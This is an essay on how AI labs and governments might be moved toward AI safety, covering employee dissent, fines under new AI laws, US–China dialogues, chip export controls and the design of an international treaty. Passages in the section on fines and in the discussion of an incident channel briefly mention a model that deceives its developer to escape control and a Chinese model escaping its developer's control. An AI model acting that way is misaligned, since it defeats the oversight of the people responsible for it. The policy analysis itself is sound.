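Researchers are well placed to persuade managers because they understand the technology, work for the same company and can raise problems in private. They can also influence managers who remain unconvinced. Executives who think of themselves as responsible scientists may dislike losing the respect of other scientists, and a company that loses researchers to a competitor loses skills it needs to build its next model. A resignation can therefore combine persuasion, acculturation and coercion.

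One way to tell whether managers are persuaded by employees' arguments or afraid of losing talent would be to look at whose objections succeed. If managers respond mainly to arguments, a junior employee with good evidence should succeed about as often as a famous researcher. Managers who fear losing talent should instead concede most to the employees competitors most want to hire.

Employees can also use a public promise against their own managers. Mikita Balesni, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, saw outside evaluators negotiating over small improvements in their access. He recalls asking colleagues why the evaluators had to negotiate when Altman had already promised employee-like access, and says nobody had a good answer. This resembles the rhetorical entrapment that activists try to use against governments, except that the critic was inside the organization.

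Employees did not manage to influence OpenAI in this case. The company dismissed Balesni and two colleagues in October for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Balesni and one of the others believe the real reason was how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Balesni says his former colleagues are now afraid to speak, which would make it harder for employees to influence the company.

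Open dissent had been rare before the summer of 2026. The Future of Life Institute found that six current employees of Anthropic, five of Google DeepMind and four of OpenAI had signed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), but none of the companies' leaders had. Signatures are a poor measure of opinion, though, because many employees may prefer to argue in private.

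### What the legal penalties are worth

Legal penalties for developers are recent. Since August 2026, Article 101 of the EU's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

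This example uses invented figures to show how a developer might weigh these fines against the profit from an earlier release. Suppose a company with annual revenue of $50 billion could release a model 30 days sooner by skipping a safety assessment, in breach of all three laws. The earlier release would bring in an extra $600 million in profit, or $20 million a day. Assume a 25% chance that a regulator detects the breach and imposes the maximum fine.

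| Law | Maximum fine ($ million) | Expected fine ($ million) | Gain from early release ($ million) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 1,500 | 375 | 600 | releases early |
| New York, repeat violation | 3 | 0.75 | 600 | releases early |
| California, one violation | 1 | 0.25 | 600 | releases early |

The EU fine would deter the company if the chance of paying it rose above 40%. It would also deter a release only two weeks early, which would bring in $280 million. The state fines are far too small to deter the company. Even if it were certain to pay, it would earn back a $1 million fine by releasing the model 72 minutes early, and a $3 million fine by releasing it less than four hours early. Fines this small might even lead managers to see them as a fee for ignoring the duty, although the evidence for this effect comes mostly from individuals.

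Small fines may be enough for some duties. California requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, and New York within 72 hours. Sending a report costs almost nothing, so a company has little reason to risk a fine and bad publicity by staying silent, unless the incident would frighten its customers or investors.

However, the states define these incidents narrowly. Most of the categories involve death, injury or a catastrophe. The remaining one covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could argue over whether an attack like the one on Hugging Face, which began during a test and injured nobody, would qualify.

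California's law also requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and follow it. This gives a company's own promises legal force, but also gives it a reason to promise less, because it cannot break a pledge to pause that it has removed. Anthropic revised its policy in the second month after the law took effect, although nothing public shows that the law influenced the revision.

Governments also have stronger powers than these fines. The European Commission can demand that a company withdraw a model from the EU market. According to the Future of Life Institute, within days of Anthropic releasing Fable 5 in June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend the model, citing national security under export-control rules. A 30-day suspension would cancel the invented company's gain from releasing early. But officials are more likely to use such powers when they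 see a threat to their own country than when a company has skipped an assessment, so these powers may do little to enforce ordinary safety duties.

### Preparing the ground for law, or delaying it

Companies that made the White House pledges of 2023 said they intended to keep them until regulations covering the same issues came into force. They then tried out testing and reporting practices that lawmakers could later adopt. Stelling and colleagues note that new legislation increasingly builds on the companies' safety frameworks, and SB 53 is an example. Legislation also influenced the frameworks, since five leading developers published fuller ones as legal deadlines in the EU and the United States approached.

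On the less favourable reading, pledges gave politicians a reason to wait. Wang and colleagues warn that a public commitment can make a company appear to have acted when it has changed nothing. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the voluntary system was eroding by July 2026, before governments had a durable alternative in place. Any delay matters more because AI models improve within months.

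Showing that pledges delayed legislation would require evidence that lawmakers were ready to act and held back because of the pledges. The EU, California and New York all passed laws while voluntary pledges were in place, so pledges do not always prevent legislation. They may still have weakened or slowed it, as chemical companies hoped their own code would do.

The case that voluntary commitments delay regulation is stronger for the White House Accord. When Trump signed it, he said AI companies should police themselves, which presents the accord as a substitute for rules. But he had already resisted calls for regulation, so the accord may have given him a better argument for a decision he had already made. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord at length, including the signatories' acknowledgment that "it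 may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". The companies could show they mean this by supporting a bill to make the accord's outside audits compulsory, including for competitors that never signed.

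## Which mechanisms can move states on AI safety

Governments can do things that no developer's pledge can, such as requiring every company to undergo outside audits or forbidding a training run. But most of the evidence on what changes governments' behavior concerns human rights, and only some of it applies to AI.

### Four differences from human rights

When a government stops torturing prisoners, those prisoners are better off whatever other governments do. But a government that makes its AI developers slow down gains much less if a rival's developers carry on, and it may fall behind. How much this matters depends partly on how dangerous governments think AI is.

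In an invented example, two rival countries must each decide whether to slow down risky AI development or race ahead. Each would lose 1,000 points in a disaster. The chance of a disaster is 2% if both slow down, 8% if only one does and 10% if both race. A country that races while its rival slows down gains an advantage worth 50 points, and the rival loses 50. A convinced government believes these probabilities, while a sceptical one thinks they are all half as high.

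| What happens | Convinced government's expected result | Sceptical government's expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Both slow down | −20 | −10 |
| It races and the rival slows down | 50 − 80 = −30 | 50 − 40 = +10 |
| It slows down and the rival races | −50 − 80 = −130 | −50 − 40 = −90 |
| Both race | −100 | −50 |

The sceptical government does better by racing, whatever its rival does. The convinced government does better by slowing down if its rival does too, but it should race if it expects its rival to race. Persuading one government may therefore change nothing unless that government also has reason to think the other will slow down.

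AI developers can also hide violations more easily than governments can hide torture. Torture victims sometimes reach a journalist or a court, but a dangerous training run has no victims until something goes wrong. Outsiders can see a large data centre from the air but not what its chips are computing. This weakens coercion and acculturation, because other governments cannot punish or disapprove of conduct they do not know about. It also makes it harder for a government persuaded of the need for AI safety to find out whether its rival is racing.

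More encouragingly, harm from AI can cross borders. A terrorist who used a model to make a biological weapon could kill people anywhere. Other governments therefore have a selfish reason to punish carelessness, as members of the Montreal Protocol did to enforce its trade ban. They can also retaliate in kind, which would make no sense as a response to torture. A government can threaten to lift the restrictions on its own developers if a rival breaks a shared promise, but carrying out that threat would make everyone less safe, including the government that made it.

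Finally, very few states matter for AI safety. The United States accounts for 75% of the computing power of the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China for 15%, according to a UN scientific panel cited in The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). Companies in these two countries develop almost all the leading general-purpose models. Statistical studies of human rights treaties give Togo the same weight as the United States, and Kelley's evidence on membership conditions comes from countries such as Latvia and Estonia. Case studies of powerful states, such as Johnston's on China and Simpson's on Britain, are more relevant to AI, but there are few of them. On the other hand, a campaign has less to do if it needs to convince two governments rather than 150.

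### Scientific assessments as persuasion

The governments that met at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023 commissioned a shared scientific assessment of advanced AI. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Twenty-nine nations, the UN, the EU and the OECD each nominated a member of its advisory panel, but the contributing experts had full discretion over the content.

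This arrangement suits persuasion because officials can question a compatriot who took part, and they cannot easily dismiss the findings as another government's propaganda. The Chinese computer scientists Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang contributed, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known Western scientists who warn about AI.

China backed the 2026 edition. The United States commented on drafts but declined to back the final version, and it is unclear why. If American officials disagreed with the findings, persuasion had failed. But the country also left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization that January, so its officials may have been avoiding international commitments. In that case, they could still use the findings without endorsing them.

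The UN's panel published a preliminary report in July 2026. Its 40 members come from 37 countries and serve three-year terms independently of any government or company. Co-chair Maria Ressa said the panel included only findings with broad scientific consensus. Requiring consensus makes its conclusions hard to dismiss as the opinion of a few alarmed scientists, but it also delays them. The panel warned that by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late to act.

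Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported that warning prominently. Its article *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) also quotes the panel's other chair, Yoshua Bengio, as saying that science cannot guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm. The Chinese government evidently did not mind the public reading this, but that does not show that any official accepted it.

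The two assessments are less independent than they look, because Bengio also led the International AI Safety Report. An American official who distrusts him or the UN has a reason to discount both.

The assessments may have more influence on governments with few settled views. The panel found that most countries, including advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess the most capable new models (The Standard, *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*). Their officials resemble the inexperienced Ukrainians whom the Council of Europe seems to have persuaded. But countries without this expertise usually have no leading developer to restrain.

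### Talks between Chinese and Western scientists

Since 2023, Bengio, Russell, Yao and Zhang have also brought Chinese and Western scientists together in small meetings called the International Dialogues on AI Safety. At the March 2024 meeting in Beijing, participants agreed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance.

These meetings satisfy most of Checkel's conditions. The subject is new, the group is small, and the speakers respect one another as scientists. However, most participants came because they were already worried, so their agreement is weak evidence that anyone changed their mind. The effect of that agreement on policy depends on whether participants can later persuade someone in power. The West German researchers who met Soviet specialists in the 1980s had a route to the Soviet leadership, because some of those specialists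 went on to advise Gorbachev. Yao and Zhang are prominent in China, but their influence on its leaders is hard to establish from outside.

### The US–China government dialogue

The United States and China agreed to hold official talks on AI when President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. The first session took place in September during the eighth round of their trade negotiations, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. At the end of a summit in Washington that month, the two governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for alerting each other to AI incidents.

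The United States and China could not agree on a name for their dialogue on AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com Staff, 2026) quotes both official texts. The American text announces a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for the technology, and the Chinese text announces an "AI Dialogue". The texts are otherwise similar, so the difference is probably harmless, but it shows how political even the wording had become.

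The dialogue's aims are sensible. Before the November summit in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides wanted to avoid misunderstandings, share good practice in testing advanced models, keep human judgement in control and warn each other of serious incidents (Mint, *Trump's Treasury Secretary*). Discussions of testing methods could involve real argument, because engineers on both sides know that current tests are poor and neither side has much to gain from being wrong.

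The table shows how far the three kinds of forum meet the conditions for persuasion. The entries are judgements based on how each forum is set up, since no researcher has yet interviewed the officials involved as Checkel did in Strasbourg.

| Condition | Scientific assessments | Scientists' dialogues | US–China government dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| The problem is new or uncertain | yes | yes | yes |
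| The audience has few settled beliefs | in many governments, but less so in Washington and Beijing | no, since most participants are already worried | no, since both governments want to lead in AI |
| The speaker belongs to the audience's group | partly, through national nominees | yes | no, since each side regards the other as a rival |
| The setting is private | the findings are public | yes | yes |
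| Politics does not dominate | mostly, although the US withheld its support | mostly | no, because the talks grew out of trade negotiations |

The most serious weakness of the official talks is their link with trade. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that Xi Jinping's main requests at the September summit included looser American controls on advanced chips. A Chinese delegate may fear that admitting a danger is serious would weaken China's case for buying those chips. The delegations are therefore likely to bargain, as members of the Council of Europe's minorities committee did.

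Some supporters of the dialogue also want it for reasons other than reaching an agreement. Former American officials told Chow (2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*) that talks would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. If American delegates are looking for vulnerabilities, they will listen carefully, but their Chinese counterparts will have good reason to say as little as possible.

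In September, Xi said at the White House that AI must always remain under human control. This is weak evidence that persuasion works on states. Roytburg points out that Xi was echoing speeches that Bengio and others had given at the UN Security Council a day earlier. But China's government had used almost the same words in its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, so Xi did not need to get them from those speeches.

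In November, Trump and Xi agreed that a human should always take part in any decision to launch a major military operation. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Bessent described the agreement to CNBC and said it would not affect competition over AI. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the summit included it. The two presidents may well believe in the rule, since neither would want a machine to start a war on his behalf. But we can learn little from a rule that every government already favours about whether argument can make a government give up something it wants. A strict version might require China to give something up, since its army hopes to use AI to act faster than its enemies, as Kitsch Liao, an Atlantic Council analyst, told VOA. However,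 the word "major" leaves each side free to decide which operations the rule covers.

Persuasion is nevertheless more likely to work for AI safety than for many human rights. A government that tortures political opponents usually knows what it is doing and wants the result, whereas neither Washington nor Beijing wants to lose control of an AI system. A higher estimate of the risk could therefore change their policy without changing their values, as it did for the convinced government in the invented example. Incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face also give officials evidence they can check for themselves.

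But each government has to believe that the other is convinced too. American officials who privately came to fear AI would still have reason to race if they thought China's leaders did not fear it. Public statements help little, because a government that wanted to race would also say it cared about safety. Trump's statements are hard to interpret. In September he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". In November he told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted AI rules for safety, according to Reuters' *Trump says he and China's Xi want moderate AI rules*. He may have changed his mind, or may have wanted to present a summit as a success.

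### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The AI summits give governments regular occasions to see who conforms. At Bletchley, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration acknowledging that the most advanced AI could cause serious and even catastrophic harm. At the third summit, in Paris in February 2025, about 60 countries, including China, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused.

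Their reasons seem to have been very different. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that too much regulation could kill the AI industry. The British government complained that the statement was unclear about global governance and contained too little on national security. Britain's refusal to sign is therefore poor evidence that it rejected safety norms, just as its long absence from the Genocide Convention did not mean it approved of genocide.

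Both countries endorsed the declaration from the next summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026. Within days, 89 countries and the EU had endorsed it, including every member of the G7 group of rich democracies, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026). China also endorsed it.

The most likely explanation for the American signature is that the text no longer called for anything Washington disliked, although only internal records could confirm this. The United States' return to the group after a year of isolation might look like acculturation, but the group's position had also moved towards that of the United States. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) describes a decisive shift away from AI's hazards and towards spreading its benefits. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers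 no binding steps* (2026) reports that the declaration contained no concrete commitments. Between Bletchley and New Delhi, the number of signatories tripled while the texts came to include less about catastrophic risk.

A powerful state can thus change its group's expectations instead of conforming to them. Research on acculturation in human rights mostly examines pressure on states that break with a group, and less often examines cases where a leading member breaks with the group and the others adjust.

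### Copied institutes and copied laws

Governments have also copied one another's AI institutions. In November 2023, Britain and the United States announced institutes to test advanced models for dangers. Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Canada set up similar bodies within about a year, and several of these institutes formed an international network.

The spread of AI safety institutes resembles that of the science councils Finnemore studied, but the case that governments are merely copying one another is weaker here, because even a country with no leading AI developer can use an institute to test the foreign models its banks and hospitals buy. To show mere copying, a researcher would have to find institutes that did little testing, or that governments had designed without considering what they needed to test.

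States can also copy each other in retreating from a norm. In 2025 Britain and the United States both dropped the word "safety" from the names of their AI institutes, which became the AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Any government that had adopted the word because respected countries used it would have less reason to keep it.

Governments have similarly mixed motives for passing AI laws. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, places heavier duties on higher-risk uses, like the EU's. Korean officials may admire the EU's approach, have learned from it, or want to make it easier for Korean firms to export to Europe. The last motive is material, and it would matter less to a government whose companies sell mainly at home.

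The UN panel counted more than 40 AI governance frameworks and ethical guidelines worldwide. They are inconsistent, and hardly anyone tests whether they work, according to WAM's *AI moving faster than governments can keep up* (2026). These conditions would make decoupling easy.

### Whose opinion matters in Washington and Beijing

Acculturation could still affect the two leading states if either cared about the opinion of a group that favoured restraint. The Trump administration shows little sign of caring. Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, and he did not sign in Paris despite criticism from European governments. Such criticism could even help him, since his supporters may like to see him defy it.

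China's government appears to care more about its standing, but largely among developing countries. In July 2026 it launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Roytburg describes it as an appeal to developing countries that do not want a few American companies to dominate AI. Pakistan, a founding member, told the Security Council that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology". China can win these countries' respect by sharing its models, and might lose some of it by joining the United States in restricting them.

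The group that the United States and China each watch most closely may consist only of the other. This is an inference, but it has some support. On the morning of the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI as it was and that this was "China's position also". A president who cites China's position to support doing nothing might find inaction awkward if China adopted strict rules. China made the same decisions as the United States on whether to sign the nuclear test ban and the landmine treaty, which suggests that the United States could also influence China.

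Acculturation would work best if it started with a rule shared by the two leading powers, which other governments would find embarrassing to reject. Both powers already claim to support human control, so a president who openly abandoned that commitment would have to explain why. Two governments could also agree on a rule more easily than eighty-nine at a summit.

Acculturation is harder to achieve in AI safety because leading in AI is a source of status. A government that slowed down might gain the admiration of scientists but lose that of the governments it most wants to impress, including its rival's. Acculturation can also take decades. AI developers release new models every few months, so a norm that took even five years to become a habit might come too late to affect the systems it was meant for.

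### Chips and leverage over Malaysia

American chip controls provide the clearest evidence of states changing their conduct on AI under outside pressure. The United States bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies have been able to rent computing power from data centres abroad. In mid-November 2026, the US Commerce Department issued a rule to stop this.

The rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the data centre will give a company based in China, Russia or certain other countries, or with a parent there, access to more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts this amount at about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips. The rule can also apply to chips a data centre already has, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access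 to Advanced Computing* (2026). The department requires extra licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because it considers the risk of smuggling there high. It also warned that it could restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion, or put companies on a trade blacklist.

Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021. On 12 November, a few days before the American rule appeared, its trade minister said the government was considering a law to monitor data centres and the chips they use (AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026)). On 18 November he said operators should comply with the American rule, and that Malaysia would inform all 117 approved projects once it knew what the rule required, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*.

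This fits coercion well. Data centres without American chips would be worth much less, and the minister asked for details of the requirements without debating their merits. His first announcement came before the rule, which is consistent with Drezner's argument that targets often give way before a threat is carried out. The planned disclosure requirement also covers only chips subject to American export controls, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). A government that wanted to know about dangerous AI development on its territory would ask about other chips too.

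Malaysia may also have had its own motives. It was already investigating a local company over possible smuggling, and its digital minister argued that strong rules would make the country a trusted place to invest. But wanting to reassure investors who depend on American approval is still a largely material motive.

The episode also shows how hard it is to detect violations. Malaysia's trade ministry did not yet know which Chinese customers its data centres served, because operators had never had to disclose this and most had signed confidentiality agreements. Some operators that rent out space for other companies' machines may not know who uses those machines. If a government does not know who is using the chips in its own country, a foreign government will struggle to find out.

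The United States wanted Malaysia to help keep computing power from China, not to make AI safer. Malaysia's response shows that the United States has enough leverage over such countries to enforce safety duties, but not that it wants to use that leverage for safety. It could do so quite easily, for example by granting chip licences only to data centres that report large training runs.

Middle powers matter for safety mainly because developers could move to them. If the United States and China both restricted dangerous training, a company might look for a country that did not. The tenth of the leading supercomputers' computing power located outside those two countries would then matter more. Control over the chip supply would also be valuable, and the United States would have a selfish reason to use it.

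Access to chips or models could also be a reward for adopting safety rules. Many developing countries depend on AI systems they can neither build nor inspect, so an offer of computing power and help with testing could make the rules attractive. But China can offer its own models without such conditions, just as the Soviet Union offered aid to Ethiopia when American pressure became uncomfortable. Conditions on access would work better if the United States and China agreed on them.

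### Leverage over China

The same chips give the United States less leverage over China. American controls on AI chips are closer to what Pape calls a strategic embargo than to sanctions. The Commerce Department says it wants to protect American technology and national security, and it has not offered China the chips in exchange for adopting certain safety measures. China therefore has no reason to adopt such measures in the hope of getting the chips.

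The United States could change this by offering to relax the controls in return for restraint it could verify. Xi's request for looser controls suggests such an offer would interest him. The possibility of this trade is the strongest argument for using coercion to influence Beijing, since no other government has anything comparable to offer.

Access to American chips might not interest China for long. China has ordered few of the H200 chips that the United States lets it buy under licence, and Bessent thinks this is because it is building its own. He also thinks Chinese chipmakers are probably many years behind, though as a defender of American policy he has reason to say so. Each new restriction gives China another reason to invest in its own chips, and as those improve, threatening to withhold American chips or offering to supply them will influence China less.

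China would also have to believe that the United States would keep its promise. Tang (2026) reports in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* that bills in Congress would let legislators review licences to sell advanced chips to China. The Commerce Department issued its November rule on the day Trump left for Asia to meet Xi. *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), an analysis by the law firm WilmerHale, notes that the government was divided over whether to issue the rule. A Chinese official could reasonably doubt that a concession from one part of this government would survive objections from another.

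A state has much more to gain by refusing AI safety demands than in most sanctions cases. If China's leaders believe that military and economic power will depend on AI, they would lose far more by giving up a lead in it than Latvia lost by giving citizenship to Russian speakers. Researchers have found that sanctions have low success rates when they are used to demand something the target government considers essential.

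### Leverage over the United States

Few governments could coerce the United States. The EU has the best-known leverage, but that leverage is over AI companies, which it can fine or prevent from selling their models in a large market. It could still influence Washington indirectly. A developer that has to assess its models for European customers might support a similar law at home, so that its American competitors would bear the same cost. So far, there is no clear sign that this influence has changed federal policy.

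The US government could also take the developers' side. If it regards foreign rules as an attack on American companies, it can threaten tariffs, and Europe depends on American models and chips. The EU is likely to have less influence over a duty the more that duty costs developers, and least where complying would make them fall behind their competitors.

China has shown that it can put material pressure on the United States. After China announced tighter controls on rare-earth exports in October 2025, the United States agreed to suspend for a year a rule extending its export controls to the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. But China wanted access to technology, and nothing suggests that it would use this leverage to make American developers more careful. It would also be hard for China to demand restraint that it was not ready to accept itself.

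### Restraint in return for restraint

Each leading power could still offer to slow down if the other did too. In Goodman and Jinks's typology this is a material incentive, because the reward is the rival's restraint. In the invented example, such an offer would be enough to get two convinced governments to slow down, if each could check what the other was doing.

Human rights research offers little evidence on such bargains, because governments do not usually stop torturing people in return for a rival doing the same. Arms control is a closer parallel. The five established nuclear powers all signed the test ban on the same day, so none of them had to go first. The parallel is limited, though, because foreign seismometers can detect a nuclear test, while a training run leaves no comparable trace.

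The incident channel could show whether a bargain of this kind is possible. If Beijing warned Washington that a Chinese model had escaped its developer's control, before American agencies could have found out, it would be giving up secrecy to make both countries safer. American officials could then see that their counterparts took the danger seriously, which a speech can't prove. Reports of incidents the other side already knew about would not provide this evidence.

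The agreement on military decisions cannot yet do this. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would monitor compliance. A general in either country who wanted to hand more decisions to machines would so far have no reason to expect the other side to notice.

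## What each mechanism implies for the design of an AI treaty

An AI safety treaty would have to settle who may join, how precisely to define members' duties, and what happens when a member breaks them. Goodman and Jinks call these the problems of conditional membership, precision of obligations and enforcement. In their 2004 article, they argue that the best answers depend on how states change their behaviour, and that designing for acculturation leads to advice that contradicts conventional wisdom among human rights scholars.

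The table applies the three problems to AI. Its entries are inferences from how each mechanism works. Goodman and Jinks were writing about human rights and might fill in some of the cells differently.

| Design question | Coercion | Persuasion | Acculturation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may join? | only states that already meet the standard, because membership works as a reward only if the treaty can withhold it | unconvinced states too, because they most need to hear the arguments, though in small meetings | as many states as possible, because pressure to conform grows with the size of the group and contact with it |
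| How precise are the duties? | a numerical limit, so that everyone knows when a penalty is due | a broad duty of care, because officials can debate what safety requires and why | a broad duty that many states can sign, plus a few visible practices, because states copy what they can see |
| What follows a breach? | loss of chips or market access, because the breach must cost more than it gains | private review by experts, because officials admit mistakes more easily in private | public grades, because other states can disapprove only of what they know about |

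In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) present a detailed draft treaty that would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival. They acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty does not exist, but believe it would appear if leaders understood the danger. Their plan therefore depends on persuasion to get the United States and China to sign, and mostly on coercion after that.

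### Who may join

A treaty built on coercion could restrict the supply of advanced chips to states that already license large training runs and admit inspectors. This would avoid the mistake the Council of Europe made when it admitted Romania on the promise of a law that Romania never passed. But it would exclude the states most likely to attract a careless developer, and officials from those states would then miss the meetings where others might persuade them or make them feel pressure to conform.

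The draft tries to avoid this choice. Any state may join if it accepts the duties, and only members may own the kinds of AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if left unsupervised. Like the Montreal Protocol, the treaty would be easy to join and would put states that stay out at a disadvantage. Scher and colleagues expect a coalition led by the United States and China to attract nearly all other states.

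The proposed treaty combines open membership with a material incentive, but it may do little for acculturation. The United States and China would at first be the only members of its executive council, and either could veto any decision. Other states could recommend changes but not vote on them. A government that joined to keep its chips, and found that two rival powers made all the rules, might never come to want the other members' respect.

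Persuasion and coercion also favor different rules for leaving the treaty. Under the draft, a state must give twelve months' notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters before leaving. This makes sense for coercion, because otherwise a state could collect chips as a member and then leave to use them without limits. But a government that is only half convinced may refuse to join if leaving would mean losing its large clusters. A trial period with an easier exit would suit persuasion better, provided the state received few extra chips during that period.

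Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but its disputed status would complicate its membership of any treaty that includes China. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement for nuclear material. Taiwan does not belong to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it lets the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect its facilities under an agreement that also includes the United States. A similar agreement could let an AI treaty's inspectors into Taiwan's chip factories without settling whether Taiwan is a state.

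### A numerical limit or a duty of care

The draft measures training runs in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs. It bans runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Smaller runs need no permission. Developers have already trained models above the ban's threshold, including DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Arms control treaties have set numerical limits before, such as the 150-kiloton cap on underground nuclear tests in a 1974 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union.

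A numerical limit on computing power suits coercion because inspectors only have to establish how much a developer used. The draft also presumes that anyone who exceeds the limit without permission is trying to build superintelligence, so a government cannot escape a penalty by arguing about the developer's intentions.

A numerical limit helps with detection too. The draft would let people keep clusters equivalent to up to 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips outside monitored buildings. Each H100 performs at most about 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so the time 16 of them would need to reach the limit is

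10²⁴ / (16 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 6.3 × 10⁷ seconds, or about two years.

Inspectors can therefore concentrate on larger clusters, unless a developer finds a way to link many small ones.

The weakness of the number is that it measures computing power, not danger. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training it. A fixed limit also becomes less useful as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds every year. At that rate, a model that once needed 10²⁴ FLOP would need 10²⁴ / 3⁴, or about 1.2 × 10²², four years later, which is barely enough to require monitoring. The draft therefore also restricts research into better methods and lets the head of its technical body change the limits immediately for up to thirty days.

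A broad duty to take reasonable care would not go out of date in this way. It would also suit persuasion, because officials would have to discuss what makes a model dangerous and what precautions are enough. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes such a rule, under which an international body might have to approve a safety case, a reasoned argument that a system is safe. But it uses limits on computing power as a substitute, because the science of AI safety is too undeveloped to support the better rule. This scientific uncertainty may make officials more open to argument, but it also makes penalties hard to justify, because a government accused of carelessness can nearly always find an expert to defend its precautions.

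When a treaty relies on acculturation, the risk of a broad duty is that states will sign it because it requires so little, as many may have done in New Delhi. A treaty could reduce this risk by including practices that outsiders can check, such as publishing a safety report for every large model. A government might still publish reports with little substance, but its peers would be able to read them.

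A treaty can combine a numerical threshold with a broad duty of care if they serve different purposes. The threshold could determine which training runs need an assessment, and the duty of care could guide the assessors. The draft partly does this. Before a run above 10²² FLOP, a member must let inspectors examine the training code and data, and American and Chinese inspectors must both approve the run in writing. A treaty could then penalize a state automatically for letting a developer skip the assessment, but leave disagreements about the assessors' judgement to discussion. An automatic penalty for breaching the duty of care would be much harder to establish, because members would first have to agree on what counted as careless.

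### One breach under three designs

Suppose a treaty requires an outside assessment before anyone trains a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. A member state lets a local developer train one with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP without an assessment. An employee of the developer tells the treaty's inspectors, who confirm the figure from records at the data centre.

Under a treaty designed for coercion, the other members stop sending the state advanced chips. The state had expected to gain $500 million from hosting the developer and to lose $2 billion if it went without chips for six months. Its cabinet had estimated a 30% chance that anyone would discover the run, and an 80% chance that the members would then agree on a penalty. The expected penalty was therefore 0.3 × 0.8 × $2 billion, or $480 million, so the breach seemed worth the risk. If the penalty had been automatic, the expected penalty would have been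 $600 million, enough to deter the state. A precise limit makes an automatic penalty possible because it leaves the members little to argue about.

The state also needs to know how to start receiving chips again. In *The Art of Coercion*, Pauly argues that threats often fail because the target expects punishment even if it complies. The more credible a threat is, he says, the less credible is the promise not to carry it out. The treaty could therefore guarantee that deliveries will resume as soon as the state has the model assessed, provided it keeps the developer from releasing the model in the meantime.

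The draft includes a similar promise for its harshest measures. As a last resort, it would let members sabotage a dangerous project, seize its chips or even bomb its data centre. A state that does so must announce what would make it stop, and stop once that happens. Pauly's argument suggests the target may still doubt this promise, particularly if it comes from a rival that would like to see the target's AI industry weakened.

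Under a treaty designed for persuasion, the state keeps its chips, and a few experts from other members meet its regulators in private. The regulators explain that they waived the assessment because the developer wanted to design medicines. The experts show them that the same model can help design a dangerous virus. The regulators had not thought of this and now require an assessment for every large model, including those below the limit. The regulators and experts might also discover that the standard assessment contains the wrong questions for medical models, and the treaty body could then improve it.

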